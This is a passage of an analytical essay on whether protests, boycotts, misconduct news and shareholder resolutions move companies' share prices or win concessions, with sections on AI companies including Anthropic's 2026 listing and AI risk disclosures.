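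*The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) calls the campaign against apartheid the most important legislative and shareholder boycott up to that time. Yet announcements that companies with South African operations were under pressure, or were withdrawing, had little discernible effect on the companies' value, because South Africa was such a small part of their business.

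### News of misconduct, 2007 to 2020

Most of these samples are small because protests and boycotts are rare. Muktadir-Al-Mukit (2026), in *Signalling ESG Misconduct*, avoids that problem by studying news of corporate misconduct, whether or not anyone protested. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance.) The data come from RepRisk, which monitors more than 150,000 sources and scores each incident for its severity and for the influence, or reach, of the outlet that reported it. The sample has 44,859 news items about 2,309 companies listed in the United States, with at most one item per company per week.

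| Average CAR | 3-day window | 7-day window |
|---|---|---|
| All items | −0.08% | −0.12% |
| Less influential media | −0.004% | −0.03% |
| More influential media | −0.14% | −0.19% |
| Less severe incidents | −0.05% | −0.13% |
| More severe incidents | −0.13% | −0.11% |
| Severe incidents in influential media | −0.18% | −0.22% |

Even severe incidents reported in influential media lowered a company's share price by only about 0.2 percent. News in obscure outlets had no detectable effect, which fits King and Soule's finding about coverage. The effect of severity was less consistent, with severe incidents leading to larger falls over three days but not over seven. Outlet, severity and a range of company characteristics together explain only about 1 percent of the variation in cumulative abnormal returns.

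Muktadir-Al-Mukit multiplies the average falls by the average company's value, $74.8 billion, to estimate losses of $60 million to $90 million. These estimates are probably too high because they assume that large and small companies lose the same percentage, whereas larger companies lost a smaller percentage in the paper's regressions.

Share prices fell most after reports of fraud, by 0.41 percent over three days and 0.70 percent over seven. Investors have reason to sell after such a report even if the public doesn't care, because the company may face fines and its accounts may be false. Environmental news had no detectable effect unless the incident was severe. For "controversial products and services", perhaps the category closest to a dispute over ethics, the three-day fall of 0.06 percent was not significant, though the seven-day fall of 0.18 percent was.

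The sample is also large enough to test the information theory another way, by comparing a company's first incident of a given kind with repeats. The three-day falls were 0.09 percent for first incidents and 0.08 percent for repeats. Muktadir-Al-Mukit counts this as support, but the 0.01-point difference is well within the margin of error.

### Long windows and crowded dates

Event studies work best over a few days. In the invented example, the random spread of 2.6 points over three days would grow to about 24 points over a 250-day trading year, enough to hide almost any effect of a protest. Small errors in the expected return also add up. If alpha is wrong by 0.02 points a day, the CAR is off by 0.06 points after three days and by 5 points after a year. An event study could not have measured what eleven years of campaigning cost Cracker Barrel.

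A less obvious problem arises when companies' prices move together. Suppose the 100 companies in the example all faced protests on the same day, and their abnormal returns had an average correlation of 0.1. They would no longer count as 100 independent pieces of evidence. The true margin of error is larger by a factor of

√(1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of companies and r the average correlation. Here the factor is 3.3, and the impressive t-statistic of −5 shrinks to −1.5.

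Epstein and Schnietz (2002) conducted an event study of the World Trade Organization talks in Seattle, which collapsed in 1999 amid environmental and labor protests. The study has only one event, however many companies it includes, because they all share the same date. The price changes also reflect what investors thought a trade agreement was worth, and the protesters may not have caused the talks to fail.

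Another problem is that prices often become more erratic around important news, so a test that assumes the usual volatility will mistake noise for an effect. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) shows how much these corrections can matter. Earlier researchers had generally agreed that cyberattacks reduce the value of the companies they hit. The paper found a similar average fall in a sample of 126 incidents, about 0.8 percent over three days, with a t-statistic of −2.4. Correcting for correlation brought the t-statistic to −1.8, and correcting for the extra volatility as well brought it to −1.0, which is not statistically significant. A newer version, *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues), reaches the same conclusion.

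The estimated loss was still 0.8 percent after the corrections, but it could no longer be confidently distinguished from zero. The correction for correlation may be too strong, because the incidents were spread over almost nine years and few of their windows can have overlapped. But most of the drop in confidence came from the correction for volatility, which applies regardless of when the incidents occurred.

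Protest studies are open to the same doubt. King and Soule's main test assumes that volatility stays at its usual level, and their cleaner results were already of borderline significance. The misconduct study is less vulnerable. Its t-statistics match those calculated by treating all 44,859 items as independent, although they are not, since there were about thirteen per trading day. But if abnormal returns on the same day were as weakly correlated as in the cyberattack sample, at 0.012, the three-day t-statistic would shrink only from −3.8 to about −3. Bringing it near −2 would take a correlation about five times as high. The average fall after misconduct news is probably real, but very small.

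### What a lower price does to a company

A 1 percent fall takes $5 million off the value of a $500 million company and $10 billion off that of a $1 trillion company. At 0.3 percent, the losses are $1.5 million and $3 billion. No company in King and Soule's period was worth a trillion dollars, and the percentages probably don't apply to companies that large. After allowing for past news coverage, King and Soule found larger falls at larger companies, while the misconduct study found smaller falls at larger companies.

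Investors who reason correctly would take $10 billion off a company's market value only if they expected its future profits to be worth $10 billion less. A picket cannot lower their expectations that much unless they think it will lead to a law or cost the company a line of business. Even a campaign that cost a trillion-dollar company $240 million would justify a fall of only 0.024 percent in its share price, which is too small for an event study of one company to detect.

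A fall in the share price reduces the value of shareholders' holdings, not the company's own funds, and those who keep their shares may recover the loss within weeks, as they did after the union boycotts. Executives have some reason to care, because they often own shares themselves and because a low price makes it more expensive to raise money by selling new ones. But they would struggle to detect a fall of 0.3 percent at a company whose abnormal returns usually vary by 1.5 points a day. Researchers can detect it only by averaging hundreds of companies. If executives react to a typical protest, they are more likely reacting to the headlines, or to calls from worried investors, than to the price.

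King and Soule acknowledged that they had not measured whether the companies changed anything, and suggested that later research do so. They did describe one target that gave in, the Long Island Lighting Company, which abandoned its nuclear plant at Shoreham, New York, after years of protest. Opponents had shifted the debate from energy to safety and evacuation, and costs rose until the company gave up. Investors also lost confidence in the plant, but the rising costs would have been reason enough to abandon it whatever the share price.

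Companies can also change when their share price has hardly moved. Many withdrew from South Africa even though investors barely reacted to the pressure or to the withdrawals. These companies did little business there, which explains both the weak reaction from investors and the companies' willingness to leave.

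## Investors and AI companies: share prices, votes and control

Investors who dislike what an AI company does can sell its shares or keep them and vote. The evidence on selling comes mostly from event studies of AI failures, fines and announcements. These studies show roughly how much investors expect an ethical failure to cost a company, and therefore how much a campaign could gain by publicizing one, although they are not about protests.

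### What an AI failure costs

Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 cases in which a listed company's AI service failed. Share prices fell on average. Small companies lost proportionally more than large ones, and recent failures led to larger losses than older ones. Failures of accuracy caused the largest falls, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness, in that order. This ranking makes sense if investors are estimating lost sales, because a chatbot that gives wrong answers drives away paying customers, while a hiring program that marks down women harms job applicants, who aren't the vendor's customers.

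*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger average short-term loss after an AI incident, 21.04 percent. But it covers only five American companies. If one had fallen 85 percent for unrelated reasons, losses of about 5 percent at each of the other four would be enough to produce that average.

For five companies whose abnormal returns vary by 1.5 points a day, chance would typically move their average three-day return by only about 1.2 points. Something else was moving these shares, though not necessarily the AI incidents. The companies had weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than companies without incidents, so they may already have been in trouble. The financial industry as a whole lost 0.13 percent over three days, which is much closer to the usual effect of misconduct news.

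In *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?*, Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat (2023) examined 31 fines of at least €450,000 that companies received between 2020 and 2022 under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. They call the fines penalties for AI ethics violations and conclude that markets do not react to them, but both claims are doubtful.

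The study covers privacy fines, which the researchers chose by size and by whether the company was listed on a stock exchange, regardless of whether it had used AI. British Airways was fined because hackers stole its customers' details, and the clothing chain H&M because managers kept notes on employees' private lives.

The conclusion about markets relies on the finding that only three of the 31 cumulative abnormal returns were significantly different from zero. But an event study of a single company can detect only very large effects, so most individual results would be insignificant even if every fine had lowered the share price. The 31 published figures average −2.1 percent over eleven trading days, with a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. That is consistent with both no reaction and the 1 to 2 percent loss that the paper gives as typical for corporate misconduct.

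Two of the three significant cases are also suspect. Google's 8.9 percent fall came in March 2020, when stock markets were crashing because of the pandemic. The largest fall, 13.4 percent at Amazon, is dated to February 2022, but Amazon had disclosed the €746 million fine in July 2021.

Companies with several fines tended to lose less each time, and Méndez-Suárez and colleagues suggest that investors treat fines as a price worth paying. Meta, the owner of Facebook, received four of the 31 fines, worth €912 million in total. The fines may also have been too small relative to the companies' value to affect share prices much. A €405 million fine is about 0.1 percent of the value of a company worth €400 billion, so it would hardly move the share price even if investors took it seriously.

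Share prices may also fall slightly after AI news that doesn't involve a failure. Keil, Martin and Schiereck (2026), in *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies*, found an average three-day return of −0.176 percent across 526 AI-related announcements by large European companies. If a company's shares fall 0.2 percent after its chatbot misbehaves, the misbehavior may have had no more effect than any AI announcement would have.

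*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang, which found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. Disclosure may soften the reaction because investors already know about the risk. But the biggest companies disclose the most AI risks and lose proportionally less from any failure, so size could produce the same pattern.

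Investors may also react to possible harms before they happen. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) looked at share prices in the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Shares in companies with low environmental, social and governance scores did 4 percentage points worse than shares in companies with high scores, after allowing for how much AI might raise the companies' productivity. The difference was greatest for scores on social matters, particularly data privacy and security, and option prices showed that investors had become more worried about large losses. If this is right, social risk matters more to investors than their small reactions to individual incidents suggest. But the study uses a single event date for all the companies, so anything else that favored high-scoring companies in those two weeks would look like an effect of ChatGPT.

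### Amazon's fall in October 2018

In October 2018, news broke that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring program because it was biased against women. Narayanan's doctoral thesis, *Designing for Ethical AI* (2025), reports that Amazon's shares fell 8 percent on 10 and 11 October, from $93.52 to $85.97 (adjusted for a later share split), and says the fall "appears to closely correlate" with the news.

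The dates match, but almost everything else in the market also fell on those days. The index figures below come from *Dow Jones closes down more than 800 points* (Youn, 2018) and the Los Angeles Times' *Stocks drop again; Dow falls 545 points* (2018).

| | 10 October | 11 October | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −6.2% | −2.0% | −8.1% |
| S&P 500 index | −3.3% | −2.1% | −5.3% |
| Nasdaq index | −4.1% | −1.3% | −5.3% |

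That leaves 2.8 points to explain if Amazon's shares have a beta of 1, meaning that they normally move in step with the market. If the beta was 1.5, which is not unusual for a technology company, the expected fall was 7.9 percent, which explains almost the whole drop. Even a 2.8-point gap would be within normal variation. If a company's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5 points a day, the standard deviation over two days is 2.1 points, which gives a t-statistic of −1.3.

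Technology shares did worse than the rest for obvious reasons. Pressman (2018), in *Tech Stocks From Apple to Amazon Got Crushed Today. Here's Why*, attributed the sell-off to rising interest rates. On 10 October, Apple lost 4 percent and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost 5 percent, though neither had built the hiring program. That was the technology sector's worst day in seven years, according to Fox Business' *Amazon, Facebook pummeled as tech stocks record worst day in 7 years*, and Amazon's shares had been falling since early September.

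The loss is also implausibly large. Amazon was worth roughly $900 billion, so 2.8 percent was about $25 billion, and it is hard to see how a discarded internal program could cost the company that much in future profits.

Narayanan applies the same method to two other companies. Estée Lauder's shares fell 11 percent in the two weeks before a BBC documentary about its use of an automated hiring assessment, and Narayanan links the fall to the documentary. Apple's shares did not fall after reports that its credit card discriminated against women, and Narayanan suggests that a dividend may have supported the price. If a fall counts as evidence that bias costs money, but the lack of a fall is attributed to some other cause, share prices cannot disprove the theory.

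### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the United States must warn investors about material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. These warnings are a second source of evidence on which harms matter financially. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that 72 percent of S&P 500 companies listed AI as a material risk, up from 12 percent in 2023.

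Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether the warnings match the harms. They collected 9,001 incidents from public databases of AI harm and 18,229 filings with the SEC, and used AI models to sort both into 24 types of risk. A human coder who checked samples mostly agreed with the models. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed before and after the incident.

Two incidents at Alphabet in November 2024 show how incidents are matched to the risks a company discloses. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had warned investors about before the incident and warned about again afterwards. Changes to Google's search engine also cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident and did not mention it in its next filing.

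Half of the 1,901 incidents, 950 in all, resembled the Turkish one. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation, surveillance and concentration of power. More recent filings are better, though not for harms to society:

| Type of harm | Never disclosed, earlier incidents | Never disclosed, recent incidents |
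|---|---|---|
| System failures | 61% (2016–2019) | 19% (2024–2026) |
| Discrimination and toxic content that demean a social group | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (2024–2026) |
| Harms to society | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (2024–2026) |

The gap also appears within individual companies, so differences in how much companies disclose cannot fully explain it. Alphabet had disclosed the risk in advance for 66 percent of its system failures and none of its harms to society; for Microsoft, the figures were 60 percent and zero. When the researchers randomly shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents, the companies appeared to have disclosed 29 percent of the harms to society in advance, compared with 1 percent in the actual data.

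Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm when somebody can make them pay for it. A weaker press, unlike a privacy violation, gives no particular person grounds to sue. This explanation fits the ranking in Song and colleagues' event study, where failures of accuracy cost companies the most. The fit is loose, though, because companies left more than half of discrimination and privacy incidents undisclosed over the whole period, even though people can sue over both. The researchers also had no data on what the incidents cost, so some of the undisclosed harms may have been expensive.

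Even the disclosed half overstates how much companies disclose, because one general sentence about a type of risk counts as a match for every later incident of that type. Only 1 percent of the incidents led a company to add wording about the technology, product or harm involved. Companies that had not disclosed a type of risk before an incident did so afterwards only 9 percent of the time. An investor who relied on these filings would learn very little about the harms that most concern campaigners.

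### Anthropic's first week on the stock market

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. Protesters gathered on both coasts. In New York, several dozen people rallied outside the Nasdaq building in Times Square, and police arrested four who sat down at the entrance (Pak, 2026, *Protestors against Anthropic IPO arrested after rally in Times Square*). Wilkins (2026), in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*, reported that the organizers wanted to protect pension savers from losses if AI shares collapsed, and that protesters also objected to Anthropic's surveillance and military work.

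More than 100 people demonstrated outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design or train their successors. Pho saw at least four of them in handcuffs for blocking the doors (*S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, 2026).

The shares had a bad week:

| Date | Price |
|---|---|
| 19 November | Offered at $83, opened at $111.50, closed at about $97 |
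| 20 November | Fell as low as $83.05, closed at $88.91 |
| 24 November | Fell below $83 for the first time, to $82.78 in early trading |

Activists blocked the doors, and Anthropic's share price fell from over $111 to below $100 within minutes of opening. Five days later it was below the offer price. An event study cannot test whether the protest caused these falls, because the shares had no trading history from which to estimate an expected return.

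Comparing Anthropic with other companies doesn't solve the problem, because whether there is a loss to explain depends on which companies are chosen. On 20 November Anthropic's shares fell 8.5 percent. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic's $83 IPO*, reported that the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD lost about 14 and 13 percent, so Anthropic did about 5 points better than they did. But when Anthropic was down 10 percent earlier in the day, Amazon and Microsoft had each lost less than 1 percent, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), so it was doing about 9 points worse than those two.

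There was also far too much other news to tell whether the protests affected the share price. Analysts and investors quoted by Reuters pointed to a skeptical market and a price of about 40 times the past year's sales, which depended on years of rapid growth. Reuters also cited worries that spending on AI was not paying off quickly enough, that politics might obstruct data centers, and that Nvidia, whose chief executive had resigned in a scandal the week before, was in turmoil. None of the people quoted in the Reuters report mentioned the protests. *The Blame Game Has Begun Over Anthropic's Turbulent Trading Debut* (Driebusch, Clark and colleagues, 2026) added poor planning by the banks and fund managers' anger at being shut out of the offering. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) quoted a fund manager who said that the shares had probably been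 overpriced, "like most IPOs" (initial public offerings).

An effect of the usual size would have been too small to detect anyway. The better estimates for past protests are around 0.3 percent, or about 29 cents on a $97 share, while Anthropic's shares moved by more than $10 within minutes of opening.

Activism may have affected the share price more slowly, through elections. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, pointed out that lawmakers who had campaigned against data centers were about to take control of Congress. If local opposition to data centers helped elect them, it may have done more to Anthropic's shares than any sit-in, but that chain of causes is much too long to trace with an event study.

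Anthropic's market value fell by about $109 billion on 20 November, which hurt its shareholders more than the company. Anthropic had already sold its shares at $83, in an offering that raised a record $93.5 billion. Much of the later demand was due to come from index funds, which buy the shares in their index regardless of ethical objections. One research firm estimated that these funds could buy up to 30 percent of the shares on offer.

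Anthropic had also warned investors about the danger that worried the San Francisco protesters. As Pho noted, it wrote in its offering documents that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who were willing to buy after reading that were unlikely to sell because of a protest about the same risk.

### Votes on AI

Shareholders who want to know more than the filings tell them can propose a resolution. After ChatGPT's release, investors and unions began to file resolutions about AI at large technology companies, and most of them asked for a report. These were among the first votes, with rounded results:

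| Company and meeting | Demand | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on misinformation generated by AI | 21% |
| Apple, February 2024 | Report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 38% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | New board committee to oversee AI | 10% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on misinformation generated by AI | 17% |
| Netflix, June 2024 | Report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 43% |
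| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on misinformation generated by AI | 18% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on how it obtains data to train AI | 36% |

All seven failed. Support of 43 percent is still remarkable compared with the 15.6 percent that Cracker Barrel's shareholders gave their first resolution on gay employees, but that resolution asked for a change of policy, which is a bigger demand than a report. The type of demand also mattered at Amazon in 2019, when a proposal to study the risks of face recognition won about 27 percent of the shareholder vote and a proposal to stop selling it to governments won about 2 percent.

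A company can also do what a defeated resolution asked without being persuaded by it. In May 2024, five months after its first vote, Microsoft published a report on how it develops AI responsibly, but it had promised the White House such a report in July 2023, before the vote.

Outside shareholders also have less voting power at companies with dual-class shares, which give founders more votes than their financial stake would. Suppose a founder owns 130 of a company's 1,000 shares, and those carry ten votes each while the rest carry one. The founder has 1,300 votes and everyone else has 870, so a resolution that everyone except the founder supports gets 40 percent of the vote and fails.

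Meta closely matches this example. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has had about 61 percent of the votes with about 13 percent of the shares. If Zuckerberg opposed the 2024 resolution, the 17 percent of votes in its favor would be about 44 percent of everyone else's votes. Alphabet's founders have had about 51 percent of the votes, so its 18 percent would be about 37 percent of the rest. Outside shareholders at Meta and Alphabet were therefore about as sympathetic as those at Apple, which has one vote per share, and the totals at Meta and Alphabet were low mainly because the founders held most of the votes.

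Recent rule changes have made it easier for companies to avoid such votes. Companies could already argue that AI products, like hiring at Cracker Barrel, are a matter of day-to-day management. In February 2025 SEC staff withdrew guidance that had favored resolutions on broad social issues. That November they said they would stop ruling on most disputes over excluded proposals for the coming season of annual meetings. A company still had to notify the SEC and give its reasons for excluding a proposal, but a shareholder who disagreed would probably have to sue, as New York's pension fund did in the 1990s. A 2025 Texas law also lets some listed companies refuse proposals from anyone who owns less than $1 million of their shares or 3 percent of the votes, which would exclude an activist with a single share, as at Cracker Barrel.

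### Who controls an AI company

A private company does not have to put outsiders' resolutions to a vote, and it usually chooses its own investors. Several of the most prominent AI developers have been private for most of their history. OpenAI has told investors that it may list its shares in 2027. Until it does, the disclosure rules do not apply to it either, although Allmendinger and colleagues linked it to more AI incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

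Critics of a privately owned company have to put pressure on it through someone else, such as public officials. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2024 it planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control. Former employees and civic groups objected. They had no votes, but they could appeal to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal power over the nonprofit's assets and might have blocked the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. When OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, the nonprofit held about 26 percent of the business and kept the right to appoint the business's board.

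OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. In theory this makes it easier to give in to a campaign, since directors can make expensive concessions without breaching their legal duty, but it does not compel them to. Only shareholders, not the other people affected, can sue if they think the directors have struck the wrong balance. At a listed company, they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on 20 November, that was about 22,500 shares.

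In 2023 Anthropic added another safeguard, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and would gradually gain the power to choose most of its directors. The trustees could side with protesters against investors, for example by appointing directors who would slow the development of more powerful models. They could also ignore both groups, because neither protesters nor ordinary shareholders elect them.

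People who bought Anthropic shares at the listing will also have to wait before they can file a shareholder resolution. Under the ownership rules that the SEC adopted in 2020, a shareholder with $25,000 of stock must hold it for a year before filing one, and a shareholder with $2,000 must hold it for three. If those rules still apply, these new owners could file their first resolutions in November 2027, and the smallest of them in November 2029.

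## Do targeted companies give in? Statistics on concessions

Researchers have tried to count how often companies meet the demands of campaigners who own no shares and so cannot file a shareholder resolution. Most of these counts cover consumer boycotts, which have a named target and are usually reported in newspapers.

### How often boycotts win a concession

King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, used five national newspapers to find boycotts of large listed American companies between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 companies in the sample, 53 (37 percent) conceded, according to a university summary quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*.

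A company counted as conceding if it publicly acknowledged the boycotters' concerns and promised to meet their demands. King's 2011 paper *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* used the same rule and gave companies six months from the announcement of the boycott. Toyota is a clear example. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted it over an advertisement that showed a Black man with a gold Toyota emblem on a tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and said it would raise its spending with minority-owned businesses by 35 percent, which was more than Jackson had demanded. The withdrawal was easy to verify, but it would take years to find out whether Toyota spent the money, and the coding rule did not require it to.

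The rule would misclassify some of the best-known campaigns. The campaign against Cracker Barrel would count as a failure because the board took more than eleven years to change the policy. The one against Nestlé could count as a success because of promises that the company later broke.

Estimates of the success rate also differ. The Kellogg School reported that about 25 percent of the boycotts in the 2011 study won a concession, although that study covered the same years and the same kind of company as the earlier study. The 25 percent figure probably comes from a sentence in the paper about previous research, which had found concessions in "at least a quarter" of prominent boycotts. If so, it is a minimum from older studies, and 37 percent is the better estimate for 1990 to 2005.

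Even that figure covers only boycotts that reached a national newspaper. If newspapers missed two boycotts for every one they reported, and none of the missed ones won anything, the true success rate would be about 12 percent. On the other hand, the data also leave out companies that give in after a private letter, before anyone calls a boycott.

The bigger gap is that nobody checked how many similar companies made the same changes without a boycott, so the 37 percent includes companies that would have changed anyway. King did use the 500 largest listed companies as a comparison to test whether the kind of company that attracts boycotts distorted the 2011 results on share prices and press coverage. Admired companies and those with a history of boycotts were more likely to become targets, but correcting for this hardly changed the results. The correction does not show what the targets would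 have done without a boycott.

The success rate may have changed since 2005 as well. In 2011 King advised companies with excellent reputations to concede early, before the coverage overwhelmed them. By 2017, when companies such as Pepsi, Uber and L.L. Bean faced politically charged boycotts, King thought that companies might do better to wait, according to Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*

### Lost money or bad press

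"Market disruption" is King's term for harm that shows up in the share price. "Mediated disruption" is damage to the company's image through a third party, usually the press. King measures it by the number of newspaper articles that follow the first report.

The boycott of StarKist tuna, a brand owned by the food company Heinz, was an attempt at mediated disruption. Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, said that the equipment used to catch the tuna killed dolphins. The aim was to brand Heinz, which wanted to look caring, as the world's largest slaughterer of dolphins. The group's executive director did not claim that the boycott would noticeably reduce Heinz's revenue.

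In the 2008 study, companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of press coverage, and coverage had a stronger effect if the company's reputation had recently declined. Whether its sales had been falling made no significant difference. King concluded that boycotts work mainly by threatening reputations. But the sales figures come from before the boycott, so the study didn't test whether companies concede once a boycott drives customers away.

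The 2011 study also tests whether falling share prices predict concessions. They did without press coverage in the analysis, though only by a lenient one-sided test. King reports that the effect became negligible once the analysis included press coverage, which suggests that managers respond to headlines rather than to the share price. The published estimates support this less clearly, because the coefficient for falling shares is 0.10 in both versions and the margin of uncertainty is also the same to two decimal places. Adding press coverage only moved the result from just inside the threshold for significance to just outside it.

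Press coverage remained significant, and articles favorable to the company seemed to help it no more than critical ones. But the effect is modest. If the published figure is an ordinary coefficient from this kind of model, one more article raised an average target's chance of conceding by less than three percentage points. The typical boycott got zero or one further article, and none got more than six. The table also gives measures of fit that are impossible for 177 yes-or-no outcomes, so it contains at least one misprint, and these numbers are less reliable than the general pattern.

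Other results in the same paper show what activists can control:

| | Share price at announcement | Further press coverage | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor is a large organization, not an informal group | No clear difference | About 10 times as much | More likely |
| Street protest accompanies the boycott | No clear difference | About twice as much | Not tested |
| Celebrity or politician supports it | No clear difference | At least 4 times as much | More likely |
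| Target has more employees | Fell more | More | No clear difference |
| Target is among the most admired companies, not unranked | Did better | About 4 times as much | No clear difference |

Activists could do little about investors' first reaction, but they could influence media coverage a great deal. The last two rows don't fit the theory well, though, because large and admired companies attracted far more articles but were no more likely to give in. One explanation, from King's earlier work, is that companies with strong reputations feel safe enough to refuse. If so, activists who target a famous company gain publicity but face a more confident opponent.

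Coverage and share prices also affect each other. King found that boycotted companies' shares did 0.37 percent better than expected on an average day of further coverage, but each earlier article about the boycott lowered that figure by about 0.7 percentage points. Only boycotts that stayed in the news for some time were therefore associated with a fall. The Kellogg School simplifies this finding to a loss of nearly 1 percent per day of coverage.

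In 1997, the National Hispanic Media Coalition, an advocacy group with more than a million members, boycotted Disney over its record of hiring Latino executives. A Los Angeles county supervisor endorsed the boycott, and all the national newspapers in King's study covered it. Disney's sales stayed strong, but its shares fell 3.5 percent below their expected level as the coverage continued. It eventually announced that it would promote eight Latinos to senior positions. The share-price figure proves little because it comes from one company, but the rest of the case is consistent with Disney conceding to protect its family brand rather than its revenue.

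### Which demands succeed, and against whom

None of these studies measured what the activists' demands would have cost the companies, which is one of the two factors in the theory of disruption and concession costs. King recorded the subject of each boycott and found that environmental, labor, consumer and religious boycotts were about equally likely to win, after allowing for the sponsor and the target. But the "labor" and "consumer" categories could each include demands as different in cost as withdrawing one advertisement and closing a factory, so this result doesn't show whether costlier demands were less likely to succeed.

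Charles Eesley and Michael Lenox addressed the question more directly in 2006, in a study of more than 600 actions by activists over environmental issues in the United States. They argued that a company's response depends on how much power the group has over that company, how urgent the matter is, and whether the request is legitimate, meaning that people would generally consider it proper. Because the request itself has to be legitimate, a respected organization gains little by asking for something that most people find unreasonable. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, cite the study for the point that this is why boycotts over some issues are more effective than others.

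If that is right, campaigners do best with demands that the public already accepts. Giugni and Grasso point out that the gay rights movement in the United States had more success winning benefits for employees' partners from Fortune 500 companies than from the federal government. Each company could grant the benefits on its own, without waiting for a majority in Congress.

*Social Protest and Corporate Change* (2016) examines campaigns by activist organizations in the 1990s and early 2000s, comparing the circumstances in which companies did and did not change. It looks for combinations of conditions rather than their separate effects. Protest worked in several ways that depended on the setting, including how visible the company's brand was and whether third parties had influence over the company. A tactic that works on a shoe company may therefore fail against a company that sells components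 to other manufacturers.

Tim Bartley and Curtis Child studied American companies that anti-sweatshop campaigners in the 1990s accused of profiting from abusive conditions in clothing and shoe factories. The campaigners singled out large companies with well-known brands, although many others bought from similar factories. The campaigns hurt sales only at some kinds of company, but they also affected share prices and, to some extent, reputations. Giugni and Grasso conclude from this research that naming and shaming can be effective "under certain circumstances", changing both a company's market and the standards by which people in its industry judge it.

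The same campaign would probably do less damage to an obscure supplier than to a famous brand. If all the famous brands in an industry respond to a campaign against one of them, comparing the target with its rivals will understate the campaign's effect.

Pressure can also reach a company through people who assess its risks. King wanted to know whether environmental protests affect companies' finances as well as their publicity (Ross, *The Price of Pollution*, 2013). King and Ion Bogdan Vasi followed the 700 largest American companies from 2004 to 2008. According to Columbia SIPA's *Social Movements, Risk Perceptions, and Economic Outcomes* (2012), activism affected companies through analysts' and investors' perceptions of environmental risk, and neither the actual harm a company did nor the amount of activism against it explained the result. Giugni and Grasso write that the activism that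 raised perceived risk came from primary stakeholders, such as shareholders who filed resolutions, and that it also affected financial performance.

This fits the role New York's pension funds played at Cracker Barrel. It does not show that activists created the worry, since shareholders and analysts read the same reports and may have reached the same conclusion independently. A higher perceived risk is also not a concession. It gives executives a reason to make changes, but they may try to persuade analysts instead.

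### What companies do instead

In 1990, two months into a boycott called by Christian Leadership for Responsible Television over the programs on which the chain advertised, Burger King paid for advertisements in national newspapers declaring its support for "traditional American values on television". King treats this as an effort to protect the company's image, not as a concession.

Mary-Hunter McDonnell and King tested how common such behavior is. They took 221 cases from 1990 to 2005 in which a listed company faced a boycott, and counted the press releases in which the company publicized its good works, such as donations, disaster relief or environmental programs. They chose press releases because a company can issue them within hours. They matched each target with a company that was not being boycotted, was similar in size and reputation, and had issued a similar number of such releases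 in the previous six months.

| Average number of good-works press releases | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Boycotted companies | 2.42 | 3.37 |
| Matched companies | 2.61 | 2.41 |

The boycotted companies issued about one more release each, while the matched companies issued slightly fewer. After adjusting for each company's total number of press releases, the boycott was associated with an increase of more than 50 percent. This is better evidence of causation than the concession rates, because the matched companies give an idea of what the targets would have done without a boycott. Results were similar in a subsample matched by industry.

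None of the press releases that companies issued after a boycott mentioned it. McDonnell and King think the companies wanted to dilute the criticism without repeating it or admitting that it had merit. Each additional article about a boycott raised the number of releases by about 12 percent. The releases did not get longer or more likely to announce a donation, and the donations did not get bigger.

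Highly ranked companies responded most strongly to a boycott, unless they had already publicized many good works, in which case they seemed to feel protected. Companies outside the rankings followed their earlier habits. Those that had issued no press releases about good works in the six months before the boycott had less than a 1 percent chance of issuing four or more afterwards, while those that had issued ten had a nearly 70 percent chance.

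The study shows that a public response is weak evidence of influence. If a company announces a scholarship fund during a dispute over surveillance, the campaign has probably got its executives' attention but has not yet won anything it asked for. The study does not show that companies issued public statements as a substitute for giving in, since a company can do both.

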